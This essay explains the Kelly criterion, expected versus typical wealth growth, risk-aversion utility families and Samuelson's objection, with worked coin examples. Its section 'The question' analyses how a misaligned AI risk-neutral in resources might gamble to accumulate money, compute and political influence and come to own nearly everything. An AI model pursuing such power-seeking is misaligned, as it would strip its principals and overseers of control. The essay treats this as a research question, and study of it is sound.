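# Kelly investing and whether maximizing long-run share suits every goal

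## Compound growth, attitudes to risk, and the question in dispute

The Kelly criterion is a rule for deciding how much of one's wealth to stake on each of a long series of favorable bets. John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, published it in 1956, and the mathematician Edward Thorp used it first at blackjack and then to run one of the earliest quantitative investment funds. The rule is to stake the fraction of wealth that maximizes the expected logarithm of wealth. Over enough bets, a bettor who follows it will almost surely end up richer than someone who follows a substantially different rule.

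People who agree on that much still disagree about whether everyone ought to bet this way. Stiffelman (2026), in *Investing is Compression*, calls Kelly's rule "the objectively optimal way to invest", on the grounds that it maximizes long-term wealth, minimizes the risk of ruin and competes well with other strategies even over short periods. The economist Paul Samuelson (2011), in *Why We Should Not Make Mean Log of Wealth Big*, first published in 1979, conceded that the Kelly bettor will very probably beat "me who acts to meet my own tastes for risk", but he kept to those tastes anyway. The dispute now matters for artificial intelligence too, because it bears on whether AI systems with different goals have reason to gather resources in the same way.

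### A bet that multiplies wealth

Suppose a gambler starts with $100 and repeatedly bets all of it on a fair coin. Heads doubles the money and tails halves it. After one toss the gambler has $200 or $50, which averages $125. After two tosses the four equally likely results are $400, $100, $100 and $25, which average $156.25. Each toss multiplies the average by 1.25, but the median, or middle result, is $100 after any even number of tosses, because the median gambler gets equal numbers of heads and tails, which cancel out.

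| Tosses | Expected wealth | Median wealth | Chance of reaching the expected figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $156 | $100 | 25% |
| 4 | $244 | $100 | 31% |
| 10 | $931 | $100 | 17% |
| 20 | $8,674 | $100 | 6% |
| 100 | $491 billion | $100 | 0.04% |

The last row is correct. Nearly all of the average comes from a few extremely lucky runs of heads, which almost no gambler experiences.

The median can also shrink while the average grows. In *Lecture 4*, course slides from the École normale supérieure in Paris, the oceanographer W. R. Young describes a broker whose stock doubles each year with probability 3/8 and halves with probability 5/8. The broker can truthfully advertise an average gain of one sixteenth a year, which compounds over 30 years to 6.16 times the original sum. An investor has about one chance in 39 of doing that well and one in nine of at least breaking even. The most likely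 result is 1/256 of the starting money. The same arithmetic applies in biology. In an example from *Cell behavior in the face of uncertainty* (2023), a population that doubles or falls to a third with equal chance grows by a sixth per generation on average, but most likely dies out.

The two figures differ because compounding multiplies returns. Clark University's *Random multiplicative processes* gives the general formulas. If each round multiplies wealth by x₁ with probability p and by x₂ with probability q = 1 − p, then after N rounds the mean factor is (px₁ + qx₂)^N, while the most probable factor is (x₁^p · x₂^q)^N. For the fair coin these are 1.25^N and 1. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and the average of many independent terms settles near its expected value. The growth rate, meaning the average change per period in the logarithm of wealth, therefore converges to p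 ln x₁ + q ln x₂ with probability one. For the coin this rate is zero, so the compounded gain or loss per toss becomes negligible, even though the dollar results still scatter widely.

The typical outcome is what happens with probability close to one over many periods, whereas rare large gains can dominate the expected outcome. Marsili, Maslov and Zhang, in *Dynamical Optimization Theory of a Diversified Portfolio*, identify the typical value with the median and point out that the mean grows faster than the median whatever the distribution of the random factors. Peters and Gell-Mann (2014), in *Evaluating gambles using dynamics*, go further and base an account of rational choice on this difference.

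The gambler cannot decide whether to play from the gap alone. If a million people each played 20 rounds with separate coins and pooled the proceeds, each person's share would be close to the expected figure, and a lone gambler who cared enough about the jackpot might accept a 94% chance of missing it. Whether that is sensible depends on what the money is worth to the gambler.

### Expected utility and the shape of risk aversion

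The standard way to represent attitudes to risk is expected utility. An agent assigns each possible outcome x a number u(x), its utility, and ranks choices by the probability-weighted average Σ p(x)·u(x). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* reports that most contemporary decision theorists take utility to measure only preference. On this reading, a utility curve that flattens out shows which gambles the agent would accept, but not how happy the agent is or how hard it would work for another dollar.

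Daniel Bernoulli argued in 1738 that money has diminishing marginal utility, meaning that an extra ducat is worth less to someone who already has many. His example was a lottery ticket with an even chance of paying 20,000 ducats or nothing. Buying it for 9,000 ducats makes sense for a rich man but not for a pauper. An agent that is risk-neutral in money, valuing each extra ducat the same, would pay 9,000 at any level of wealth, since the ticket is worth 10,000 on average. Bernoulli proposed that utility follows the logarithm of wealth, which makes the purchase worthwhile only for someone who owns more than 49,500 ducats.

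The logarithm belongs to a family of curves that differ in a single number, the relative risk aversion η (eta). It measures how fast the value of extra wealth falls in proportion to wealth; formally, η = −w·u″(w)/u′(w). When η is the same at every level of wealth w, economists speak of constant relative risk aversion, or CRRA, and the utility function is

u(w) = w^(1−η)/(1−η), with u(w) = ln w in the case η = 1.

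Under this formula, the next dollar is worth w^(−η) to an agent with wealth w. Doubling the agent's wealth leaves that value unchanged when η = 0 (risk neutrality), halves it when η = 1, and cuts it to a quarter when η = 2.

A CRRA agent stakes the same fraction of its wealth however rich it becomes. *Conditional Rényi Divergences and Horse Betting* uses an objective for a gambler at the races that shows why. If the gambler starts with wealth γ and the race multiplies it by S, utility is (γS)^(1−η)/(1−η), so γ scales every option by the same amount and cannot change their order. The fraction depends on η. Suppose the gambler with the doubling-or-halving coin can choose how much to bet and keep the rest in cash. At η = 2, the best stake is about 24% of wealth. At η = 1, it is half, which is the Kelly stake for this coin and raises the typical growth rate from zero to about 6% a toss. At η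 = ½ or lower, including risk neutrality, the gambler bets everything each time.

A different family has constant absolute risk aversion, or CARA:

u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw), where α sets the degree of caution.

As a CARA agent gets richer, it keeps staking the same amount of money, which is a shrinking fraction of its wealth. With α = 0.01 per dollar, the best stake on the coin is about $46, whether the gambler owns $100 or $10 million. In *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), the research organization Forethought recommends CARA utility functions as a model for AI systems and gives an example of how much the setting of α matters. An AI with α = 0.000001 is roughly indifferent between $1,000 for certain and an even chance of $2,001 or nothing, which is close to risk neutrality. The same AI is very cautious once the sums reach many millions.

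### Three aims that come apart

People arguing over Kelly betting often conflate three goals an investor might have: the highest expected wealth, the fastest typical growth, and the largest share of everyone's total wealth. These goals can lead to different choices when investments are risky and repeated, though they rarely conflict for a single sure investment.

Fight Finance's *Geometric and Arithmetic Averages*, a set of teaching notes, uses two investments from a 1971 article by Samuelson. The risky one turns each dollar into $2.70 or $0.30 with equal chance, and the milder one turns it into $1.44 or $0.81. The risky investment has the higher mean per round, 1.5 against 1.125, but its typical growth factor is 0.9, against 1.08 for the milder one. After 20 rounds, $100 left in the risky investment has an expected value of about $332,500 and a typical value of $12. The same amount in the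 milder one has an expected value of about $1,050 and a typical value of $466. An agent that wants the most wealth in expectation takes the risky investment, and an agent that wants the fastest typical growth takes the milder one, even though both are right about the odds.

An agent's share also depends on what everyone else is doing, which neither calculation includes. Share is the agent's wealth or influence divided by the total. If its wealth rises from $100 to $150 while the wealth of all others rises from $100 to $300, its share falls from a half to a third even though it has grown richer. If instead everybody holds the same investment in the same proportion, and it pays or fails for all of them at once, a crash that wipes out most of their wealth leaves every share unchanged. That loss would not matter to an agent that cares only about share, but it would matter to one that needs a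 certain amount of money to live on.

### Ceilings, and what the resources are for

Goals also differ in whether they are bounded, meaning that there is a limit to how much any outcome could be worth to the agent. CARA utility is bounded because it never exceeds 1. With α = 0.01 and no initial wealth, an agent would take a certain $500 over a 99% chance of owning everything there is, because $500 already brings it 99.3% of the way to the limit. CRRA utility has an upper limit when η is above 1 but not when η is 1 or less, so logarithmic utility (η = 1) is unbounded even though it is risk-averse.

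The classic illustration is the St. Petersburg game, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes. A fair coin is tossed until it first lands heads, and if that happens on toss n the player receives $2^n. Each possible length of the game adds one dollar to the expected payout, which is therefore infinite. Yet a player with logarithmic utility and no other wealth would swap the game for $4. Diminishing marginal utility makes the game's expected utility finite only when the prizes are in money. If the prizes are amounts of utility, and utility has no upper limit, the expected value is infinite again. Boundedness and risk neutrality are separate properties. An agent that values every percentage point of the total equally is risk-neutral in share, but its goal is still bounded because nobody can hold more than 100%.

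That example also shows why we need to say what an agent is risk-neutral about. If everyone else's combined wealth stays at $100, an agent with $100 has half of the total, with $200 it has two thirds, and with $300 it has three quarters. Each additional $100 adds less to the agent's share, so an agent that is risk-neutral in share is risk-averse in resources.

The same goes for any final goal that an agent uses resources to pursue. Forethought imagines an AI that seeks only to maximize the expected number of paperclips. If every unit of resources makes one more paperclip, the AI is risk-neutral in resources as well as in paperclips. If instead the easy ore runs out and the number of paperclips grows only with the square root of resources, the AI remains risk-neutral in paperclips but behaves toward resources like a CRRA agent with η = ½. (It would still bet everything on the doubling-or-halving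 coin.) So to infer an agent's investment policy from its final goal, one must also know how much additional resources would advance that goal.

### The question

A misaligned AI, meaning one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, might have reason to accumulate money, computing power and political influence whatever its goal, because these are useful for almost anything. In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, posting as paulfchristiano (2019), considered the hypothesis that a similarly sized group of humans could match any strategy such an AI used and capture a similar amount of "flexible influence", his term for resources and power that one can decide how to use later.

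The hypothesis would be quite plausible if one way of accumulating resources were best for every goal. An AI acting for a person or group, its principal, could copy whatever the misaligned AI did to gain influence, and the principal could decide later how to use the gains. Kelly's defenders seem to offer such a method. But suppose Samuelson is right that the best method depends on one's attitude to risk. Suppose also that the misaligned AI is risk-neutral in resources, while the people on the other side are not. The misaligned AI might then repeatedly stake everything on gambles that most people would refuse. An aligned AI able to copy those gambles might decline to, because its principal would typically end up with almost nothing. But if it declines and the gambles pay off, which is unlikely, the misaligned AI will own nearly everything.

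Matching a rival's influence would not guarantee a good future either. In a comment on Christiano's post, Wei Dai distinguished the claim that people can capture a similar amount of influence from the stronger claim that doing so would lead to an acceptable outcome. The dispute over Kelly betting is mainly about the first claim, specifically whether agents who want different things from their resources would have reason to make the same bets to acquire them.

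## The Kelly criterion: the stake that maximizes long-run growth

Bernoulli chose the logarithm because he thought it described what money is worth to people. Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, arrived at the logarithm through telephone engineering, without asking what money is worth. Eight years earlier Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had defined the rate in bits at which a noisy channel transmits information, and proved that a suitable code could deliver messages at that rate with as few errors as one liked. Kelly wanted to know whether the rate meant anything when nobody was using a code. Penalties for errors would depend on what the messages were for, so he looked for a situation in which the value of the information would follow from the channel alone, and chose a gambler with a private wire.

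### The private wire

The wire carries the results of baseball games between equally matched teams, and the gambler receives them while bookmakers are still taking bets at even money. If the wire never errs, he bets everything on every game and doubles his money each time. Suppose instead that each message is right with probability q and wrong with probability p = 1 − q. Betting everything still gives the highest expected capital, (2q)^N times the starting sum after N bets, but the first wrong message leaves him with nothing. So Kelly had the gambler bet the same fraction of his capital every time and worked out which fraction makes the capital grow fastest. The answer is 2q − 1. With logarithms to base 2, the growth rate at that stake is

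G = 1 + p log₂ p + q log₂ q,

which is exactly Shannon's transmission rate for the wire. A wire that is right 60% of the time carries 0.029 bits per message, and a gambler who makes the best use of it doubles his capital about once every 34 bets, because 1/0.029 is about 34.

The link also holds for races with many runners. The gambler divides his whole capital among the runners in proportion to each one's chance of winning, given the message, and ignores the posted odds. This works only if the track keeps no percentage of the bets. If it takes a cut, he should hold some cash back. Unlike someone maximizing expected winnings, he may also back a few runners on which he expects to lose money, because those bets pay off in races where his others fail.

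Ziemba and MacLean credit Henry Latané with bringing the logarithmic criterion to finance independently of Kelly in *Using the Kelly Criterion for Investing*. Leo Breiman gave general proofs in 1961. By then Shannon had shown Kelly's paper to Edward Thorp, who had just worked out how to count cards at blackjack. Thorp could tell from the count when the remaining cards favored him, but he also needed to know how much to bet. Thorp (2006) recalls in *The Kelly Criterion in Blackjack Sports Betting, and the Stock Market* that his basic rule was to bet a fraction of his bankroll equal to his expected gain per dollar. He then reduced that fraction, partly because a card counter has to make small losing bets while waiting for good cards.

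Thorp began using the rule for securities in 1969, in a partnership he managed. By his own account, the partnership and its successors compounded at about 20% a year until 1998, over roughly 1.25 million bets averaging $65,000. The record is good evidence that Thorp had an edge but weaker evidence for Kelly staking, since someone who found that many mispriced securities would have made money under a wide range of staking rules.

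### The stake for a 60/40 coin

Take a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, and a gambler who can bet on heads at even money. If the gambler stakes a fraction f of current wealth, a win multiplies wealth by 1 + f and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f. With these two factors, the growth rate is

g(f) = 0.6 ln(1 + f) + 0.4 ln(1 − f).

At the best stake, a small increase in f adds as much growth through the wins as it removes through the losses. Setting the derivative to zero gives

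0.6/(1 + f) = 0.4/(1 − f),

so 0.6 − 0.6f = 0.4 + 0.4f, and f = 0.2. The second derivative is negative at every stake, so this is the only maximum. The Kelly stake is 20% of wealth, and wealth then grows at about 2.0% a bet.

For any even-money bet the same steps give f = p − q, where p is now the chance of winning and q the chance of losing. If a winning bet pays b dollars for each dollar staked, the Kelly stake is (bp − q)/b. Gamblers remember this as "edge over odds".

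The table shows what happens to $100 over 100 bets at four stakes. Typical wealth is the median, which here is the result of 60 wins and 40 losses.

| Stake | Growth rate per bet | Expected wealth | Typical wealth | Chance of finishing above $100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.50% | $724 | $450 | 94% |
| 20% | 2.01% | $5,050 | $749 | 82% |
| 40% | −0.24% | $220,000 | $78 | 46% |
| 100% | minus infinity | $8.3 billion | $0 | 0.6^100 |

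Expected wealth rises with each row of the table. In the last row it is 1.2^100 times the starting sum, but only a gambler who wins all 100 bets has any money left. The chance of that is 0.6^100, or about one in 15 billion trillion.

The 40% stake is less extreme, but it still typically loses money on a coin that favors the gambler. One win and one loss at that stake leave 84% of the money (1.4 × 0.6 = 0.84), compared with 96% at a 20% stake. The coin's extra wins don't quite make up for the larger loss. The growth rate falls to zero at a stake of about 38.9%. Thorp states that, with probability one, wealth eventually exceeds every bound at any stake below such a break-even point and shrinks toward zero at any stake above it. Exactly at the break-even stake, wealth swings between enormous and tiny values forever.

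### From coins to stocks

A stock can do many things in a year besides win or lose. Thorp handles this by cutting time into ever shorter steps. Suppose an investor keeps a fraction f of wealth in a risky asset with expected return μ and volatility σ (the standard deviation of its annual return), and the rest in a safe asset that pays r. The growth rate is then

g(f) = r + f(μ − r) − ½σ²f².

The second term is the reward for taking risk, which is proportional to the stake. The third is the cost of volatility, which is proportional to the square of the stake. Growth is highest at f = (μ − r)/σ². For an investor with constant relative risk aversion η, the best stake is

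f = (μ − r)/(ησ²),

so the Kelly investor is the one with η = 1. If the risky asset returns five percentage points more than the safe one and has a volatility of 20%, the Kelly stake is 0.05/0.04, or 125% of wealth. The investor borrows a quarter of the value of the portfolio's own capital to buy more. An investor with η = 2 puts in 62.5% and keeps the remainder safe. As η approaches zero the stake grows without limit, so an investor who is risk-neutral in wealth would borrow as much as lenders allowed.

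Ziemba and MacLean state the same relation as a rule: the investor bets 1/η of the Kelly stake. They note that the rule is exact when the asset's returns are lognormal, the case the growth formula describes, and is otherwise an approximation that can be very poor. It is close for the 60/40 coin, where the best stake at η = 2 is 10.1% and the rule gives 10%.

The formula is sensitive to its inputs. Using rough historical figures for the S&P 500 index (a return of 11%, a volatility of 15% and a safe rate of 6%), Thorp gets a Kelly stake of 222% of wealth. If the investor pays 8% to borrow, the stake drops to 133%. The formula also assumes that prices move smoothly enough for the investor to keep adjusting the portfolio, but they sometimes jump. In October 1987 the index fell 23% in one day. Thorp's figures for Berkshire Hathaway, Warren Buffett's company, imply a stake of 6.2 times wealth,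 though Thorp advised against it. At that stake, a 23% fall would cost more than the investor owns.

### Betting less than the Kelly stake

Many people who accept Kelly's reasoning bet only a fixed fraction of the Kelly stake, which is known as fractional Kelly. The stock with a 5% excess return shows why this gives up so little growth. At the full Kelly stake of 125%, the reward for risk adds 6.25 percentage points a year and volatility subtracts 3.125, so wealth grows 3.125 points faster than in the safe asset. Halving the stake halves the reward to 3.125 points but quarters the loss from volatility to about 0.78. The investor still gets 2.34 points, three quarters of the original excess growth. In general, betting a fraction c of the Kelly stake keeps c(2 − c) of the excess growth. At c = 2, no excess growth is left, because doubling the stake doubles the reward but quadruples the loss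 from volatility.

For the coin, the 10% stake is half Kelly, and its growth rate of 1.50% is again about three quarters of the maximum.

Betting half the Kelly stake reduces risk by much more than a quarter. When the safe rate is zero, Thorp finds that a full Kelly investor has a one-in-two chance of losing half the starting capital at some point, compared with one in eight for a half Kelly investor. Someone betting the full stake with a growth rate of 10% a year must wait 80 years to be 98% sure of being ahead. The same formulas give a wait of about 36 years at half Kelly. Thorp reports that most gamblers and investors he knows of strongly prefer to bet close to half Kelly.

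Full Kelly stakes can also look reckless. Ziemba and MacLean describe an investment by the fund manager Mohnish Pabrai. Over two years, it had an 80% chance of at least doubling, a 19% chance of breaking even and a 1% chance of losing everything. The Kelly stake was 97.5% of wealth. Pabrai put in 10%, which may have been sensible given his other opportunities and the chance that he had misjudged the probabilities.

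Ziemba and MacLean call the logarithm "the most risky utility function one should ever consider", because betting more than the Kelly stake reduces growth and increases risk. That is sound advice for anyone who wants growth or safety, but it does not apply to an agent with η = ½, who knowingly gives up typical growth for a higher expected value.

### What the theorems prove

Kelly compared his gambler only with others who bet a fixed fraction of their capital, and he noted that theorems about more flexible rivals "remain to be proved". Breiman proved them in *Optimal Gambling Systems for Favorable Games* for independent repetitions of the same game, against rivals who may change their stakes based on any past events.

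His first result is that, with probability one, the ratio of a rival's wealth to the Kelly bettor's converges to a finite limit whose expected value is at most one. His second result uses the rival's shortfall on each bet, which is the maximum growth rate minus the rival's expected growth in the logarithm of wealth, given the results so far. If the rival never risks everything on one bet, the Kelly bettor's wealth becomes an infinitely large multiple of the rival's exactly when the sum of these shortfalls over all bets is infinite (ignoring events of probability zero).

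In the claim that Kelly beats any "essentially different" strategy, "essentially different" means that the strategy's total shortfall in growth increases without limit. On the 60/40 coin, someone who always stakes 10% gives up about 0.005 of growth on every bet, so the Kelly bettor eventually gets ahead by any given factor. Someone who stakes 10% for the first 50 bets and then switches to 20% gives up only about 0.25 in total. After the switch, the ratio between the two fortunes stays fixed, so if the coin loses often enough in the first 50 bets, the cautious gambler can be permanently richer.

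The third result, from Breiman, concerns the expected number of bets needed to reach a given level of wealth. As that level rises, the number of extra bets a rival needs approaches the rival's total shortfall divided by the maximum growth rate. The theorem excludes games whose logarithmic results are all multiples of one number, which makes little difference in practice. The delay is about 13 bets for the gambler who switched after 50 bets, but it grows without limit for the one who never switches. Multiplying wealth by 1,000 takes about 343 bets at the Kelly stake and 459 at half of it. A rival may reach a particular target sooner on average than the Kelly bettor, but the number of bets saved has an upper limit that is the same for all targets and all rivals.

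The Kelly stake is the fastest way to reach a distant goal, but not necessarily a near one. Breiman could not find the quickest strategy for a fixed target. He guessed that the gambler should follow Kelly's rule until the target is close enough, then bet just enough to reach it. A deadline can also change the best strategy. In one of Thorp's examples, a gambler has ten even-money bets in which to turn $1 into $1,024. Betting everything each time is the only strategy with any chance of success.

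Algoet and Cover (1988), in *Asymptotic Optimality and Asymptotic Equipartition Properties of Log-Optimum Investment*, dropped the assumption that every round is alike and let returns follow any pattern and depend on the past in any way. The investor maximizes the expected logarithm of each period's return given what is known at the time. They proved that, with probability one, no rival strategy can keep getting ahead by a factor that grows exponentially. Their theorem covers far more markets than Breiman's, but its conclusion is weaker because it does not by itself imply that the Kelly investor outgrows the rival. Breiman proved the result about expected time for repeated independent bets.

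Algoet and Cover also show that the chance of a rival ever being more than λ times as rich as the Kelly investor is at most 1/λ. A gambler who stakes everything on every toss of the 60/40 coin reaches this limit. The chance of ten straight wins is about one in 165, and those wins would leave the gambler about 165 times as rich as the Kelly bettor.

None of these theorems specifies how long the long run is. After 100 tosses of the 60/40 coin, the Kelly bettor has about a 70% chance of being ahead of someone who staked 10% on the same tosses. Raising that to 98% takes roughly 1,600 tosses. A coin that lands heads 51% of the time gives the bettor an advantage close to a good card counter's average, and the Kelly stake is 2%. Thorp calculates that after 10,000 bets this stake leads a 1% or 3% stake by only half a standard deviation, which amounts to about a 69% chance of being ahead. He finds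 that a lead of two standard deviations takes 160,000 bets. *On the Extensive Number of Plays to Achieve Superior Performance* reaches a similar conclusion for risky business ventures and undiversified speculative stocks, but finds that a moderate number of plays can be enough when risk is low.

### What the rule needs, and what happens when the odds are wrong

The theory requires many bets, winnings that the gambler can reinvest, stakes of any size, and known odds. Kelly illustrated the importance of reinvestment with a gambler whose wife lets him bet one dollar a week but not reinvest his winnings. His gains then add up instead of compounding. He should put the whole dollar on whichever bet has the highest expected return, and with probability one he will get ahead of anyone who divides the money differently.

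Indivisible stakes are a smaller problem. A gambler who always bets a fraction of what is left can't go broke unless a casino's minimum bet stops the stakes from shrinking far enough. Thorp notes that this risk is negligible if the minimum is small compared with the starting bankroll. Simultaneous bets need more care because the right stakes depend on how the outcomes are related. Someone betting on two 60/40 coins should stake about 19% on each if they are independent, but only 10% on each if they always land the same way, because the two bets then amount to a single bet of 20%.

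Knowing the odds is the hardest condition to meet outside a casino. Suppose a gambler believes that a coin lands heads 60% of the time and stakes 20% of their wealth on each toss, but the true figure is 55%. Wealth would have grown by 0.5% a bet with the right stake of 10%, but at 20% growth is slightly below zero. The opposite mistake loses a much smaller share of the possible growth. A gambler who takes a 60% coin for a 55% one stakes 10% and still gets about three quarters of the maximum growth.

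Thorp thinks investors should expect to overestimate their advantage and so bet too much, which costs more than betting too little. A strategy that looks good in past data may owe some of its success to chance, and one that works attracts other people's money, which shrinks the advantage. He therefore recommends betting less than the calculated stake, regardless of an investor's taste for risk. When he tested a sports betting system in 1994 with a bankroll of $50,000, he used deliberately low estimates of its advantage. The system made $123,000 in 101 days of betting, more than he had forecast, and he attributes some of the excess to luck.

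Stiffelman gives an exact formula for the cost of mistaken odds when the track keeps no percentage. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities W is from another set P:

D(P‖W) = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/wᵢ).

Let P be the true probabilities, Q the probabilities implied by the market's odds, and W the fractions of wealth that the bettor puts on each outcome. The growth rate is then

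g = D(P‖Q) − D(P‖W).

Staking 20% of wealth on heads is equivalent to putting 60% on heads and 40% on tails, because at even money the bet on tails cancels an equal amount of the bet on heads. If the coin lands heads 60% of the time, W matches P, the second term disappears and growth is the full 2.0%. If the bettor thinks the chance of heads is 55% and bets accordingly, the second term is about 0.5%, which leaves the 1.5% in the table. A bettor makes money in the long run only by being closer to the truth than the market is. The gambler who mistook a 55% coin for a 60% one was right about which way the market erred, but that was not enough to make money.

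### Two reasons for the same stake

Maximizing the growth rate and maximizing the expected logarithm of final wealth lead to the same stake. If X₀ is the starting wealth and Xₙ the wealth after n bets at a constant fraction f, then

E[ln Xₙ] = ln X₀ + n · g(f).

The starting wealth and the number of bets, n, do not depend on f, so the stake that maximizes g(f) also maximizes the expected logarithm of wealth for any n. But someone with Bernoulli's logarithmic utility chooses this stake, 20%, because a given proportional change in wealth matters equally at every level of wealth, while Kelly's gambler chooses it because it makes repeated bets compound fastest. Kelly wrote that the reason had nothing to do with the value the gambler attached to his money.

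Logarithmic utility and the growth argument differ when there is only one toss. If the gambler's bankroll is their whole fortune, staking exactly 20% of it still maximizes expected logarithmic utility. The growth argument gives no reason to stop at 20%, because there is no long run. Thorp points out that on a single toss, any larger stake finishes ahead of Kelly's if the coin comes up heads, which has a 60% chance of happening. Kelly accepted that if the game ends after a set number of bets, the right stake depends on how the gambler values being broke compared with having a fortune.

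## Samuelson's objection and the replies to it

Every investor stops betting eventually, so Kelly's concession about games with a set number of bets applies to everyone. Kelly's followers could answer that the number is often large, and that over many bets the growth-maximizing stake almost surely comes out ahead. Samuelson accepted this but argued for more than forty years that it does not settle how anyone should bet.

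Samuelson (2011), in *The “Fallacy” of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences of Investing*, first published in 1971, grants that a growth maximizer is "virtually certain" to end a long sequence with more money than a rival. He granted this again in 1979. But he assumes that a rational investor ranks strategies by the expected utility of final wealth. A strategy that leaves the investor behind in 999 cases out of 1,000 can still have the higher expected utility if its one success is valuable enough, or if it avoids one terrible failure.

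Ten tosses of the 60/40 coin illustrate this. A gambler who stakes everything each time has a 0.6% chance of turning $100 into $102,400 and otherwise ends with nothing, so the Kelly bettor finishes ahead 99.4% of the time. Yet the all-in gambler's expected wealth is $619, against $148 for the Kelly bettor. After 20 tosses, the Kelly bettor is 99.996% likely to be ahead, but expected wealth is $3,834 for the all-in gambler and $219 for the Kelly bettor. As the game gets longer, the all-in gambler becomes more likely to finish behind, but the all-in strategy's advantage in expected wealth grows. Someone who is risk-neutral in wealth should therefore keep betting everything.

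### The stake for each attitude to risk

The all-in gambler is an extreme case, but the same thing happens to every CRRA agent except the logarithmic one. After n tosses, final wealth is the starting sum X₀ multiplied by n independent factors. The average of a product of independent factors is the product of their averages, so expected utility is

E[u] = X₀^(1−η)/(1−η) · M(f)^n, where M(f) = 0.6(1 + f)^(1−η) + 0.4(1 − f)^(1−η).

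The number of tosses appears only as an exponent. An agent with η below 1 wants M to be as large as possible. An agent with η above 1 wants M to be as small as possible, because the term in front of it is negative. In both cases the best f is the same for one toss as for a million. Setting the derivative of M to zero gives

(1 + f)/(1 − f) = 1.5^(1/η).

The best stake is 38.5% of wealth at η = ½, 20% at η = 1 and 10.1% at η = 2. As η approaches zero, the right-hand side grows without limit and the stake approaches 100%. These stakes remain the best even if the agent can vary them from toss to toss. On the last toss, the best fraction is the same at every level of wealth, so the results of earlier tosses can't affect it. The same reasoning applies to each earlier toss in turn.

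The table gives the certain sum that each agent would value as highly as 100 tosses at a given stake, starting with $100.

| Agent | Staking 10.1% | Staking 20% (Kelly) | Staking 38.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| η = ½ | $581 | $1,979 | $5,050 |
| η = 1 | $455 | $749 | $111 |
| η = 2 | $276 | $100 | $0.03 |

The Kelly stake has the best typical outcome in every row because the coin is the same for all three. But the agent with η = 2 values 100 tosses at the Kelly stake at exactly the $100 it started with, so it would be just as happy not to play. This is true for any number of tosses, since 0.6/1.2 + 0.4/0.8 is exactly 1. At its own stake, the value it places on playing grows by about 1% per toss. The agent with η = ½ values Kelly staking at 3% growth per toss and its own stake at 4%, so the loss from copying Kelly compounds. Samuelson meant this when he wrote that for such utilities the growth-maximizing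 strategy is "never a good approximation".

These valuations come almost entirely from rare histories. Over 1,000 tosses, the chance of 650 or more heads is below 0.1%, but those histories supply more than 99% of the expected utility that the η = ½ agent gets from its 38.5% stake. The chance of 550 or fewer heads is also below 0.1%, but those histories would account for more than 99% of the η = 2 agent's expected disutility if it staked 20%.

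In his later essay *The Backward Art of Investing Money*, Samuelson concluded that only people with logarithmic utility should maximize growth. He called seeking the best chance of winning the biggest lottery "a stupid desideratum".

### The colleague who wanted a hundred bets

Samuelson had first made the point about a simpler kind of bet, in which winnings add up instead of compounding. In *Risk and Uncertainty* (1963), he recalled offering some colleagues at lunch a bet on a coin toss, in which they would win $200 if they called it correctly and lose $100 if they didn't. One refused because "I would feel the $100 loss more than the $200 gain", but offered to take 100 such bets, since the law of averages would then make him almost sure to win.

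His arithmetic was right. A hundred bets have an expected profit of $5,000, and he would lose money only if he called 33 or fewer tosses correctly, which has a probability of about one in 2,300. Samuelson objected that he was considering only the probability of a loss and not its size, which could reach $10,000. He pointed out that the same reasoning would justify paying any price to play the St. Petersburg game, because someone who repeats it often enough is almost certain to come out ahead.

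Samuelson also considered the rule of always choosing the option more likely to leave you better off, and found that its rankings can form a cycle. Suppose X gives a 51% chance of a small gain and a 49% chance of a large loss, Y changes nothing, and Z gives a 51% chance of a small loss and a 49% chance of a large gain. The rule ranks X above Y, and Y above Z. But if X and Z are independent, Z turns out better than X unless the small gain and the small loss occur together, which happens only 26% of the time, so the rule also ranks Z above X. Kelly's criterion avoids such cycles because it ranks strategies by a single number, their growth rate. However, this consistency does not give someone with other tastes a reason to adopt it.

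Samuelson's verdict on his colleague rests on a theorem. If taking a certain bet would lower a person's expected utility at every level of wealth within some range, then no series of such bets that stays within the range can be worth taking. Once a person who has committed to 100 bets has played 99, the last bet would lower their expected utility whatever their wealth is by then, so 99 bets are better than 100. By the same reasoning, 98 are better than 99, and so on down to none.

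A CARA agent fits the theorem exactly, because its wealth has no effect on which bets it accepts. It refuses Samuelson's bet whenever α is above about 0.0048 per dollar. At α = 0.01, one bet multiplies the expected value of e^(−αw), which the agent wants to minimize, by 1.43, and a hundred bets multiply it by 1.43^100.

The colleague may have had different tastes. He may have taken his wealth at lunch as a baseline and cared four times as much about each dollar below it as about a dollar above it. One bet would then be worth ½ × 200 − ½ × 400 = −100 to him, and two bets would be worth −50, so he would refuse both offers. Samuelson reports that he did refuse two. Three bets would be worth +37.5, and a hundred nearly 5,000. Such a man maximizes expected utility and is entitled to his answer. The theorem does not cover him because he would accept a single bet once he was at least $100 ahead,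 when a loss could no longer take him below the baseline.

Samuelson anticipated this in a footnote, where he warned that someone might accept a long series if they would take the single bet at higher levels of wealth and losses did not become infinitely painful to them. In 1999 the finance theorist Stephen Ross gave general conditions under which a person who refuses one favorable bet will accept a long enough series of them. Whelan (2024), in *Samuelson’s Fallacy of Large Numbers With Decreasing Absolute Risk Aversion*, summarizes these conditions as requiring that losing outcomes reduce utility only by a limited amount, while winning ones can add to it without limit. In the four-to-one example, the pain of a losing run grows only in proportion to the dollars lost, while the probability of such a run falls much faster.

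Ross's conditions rule out many of the tastes that economists usually assume. For CRRA agents with η above 1, utility is bounded above and falls without limit as wealth approaches zero. Whelan calculates the minimum wealth at which such people would accept several of Samuelson's bets at once. At η = 2, the minimum is $401 for one bet and $1,103 for eleven. Someone with $420 would take one bet and refuse two, the opposite of what the colleague wanted. Whelan also shows that for small bets the minimum rises with the number of bets for anyone whose absolute risk aversion falls as they get richer. So Samuelson was right about people with these tastes, though the theorem doesn't cover everyone who turns down a favorable bet.

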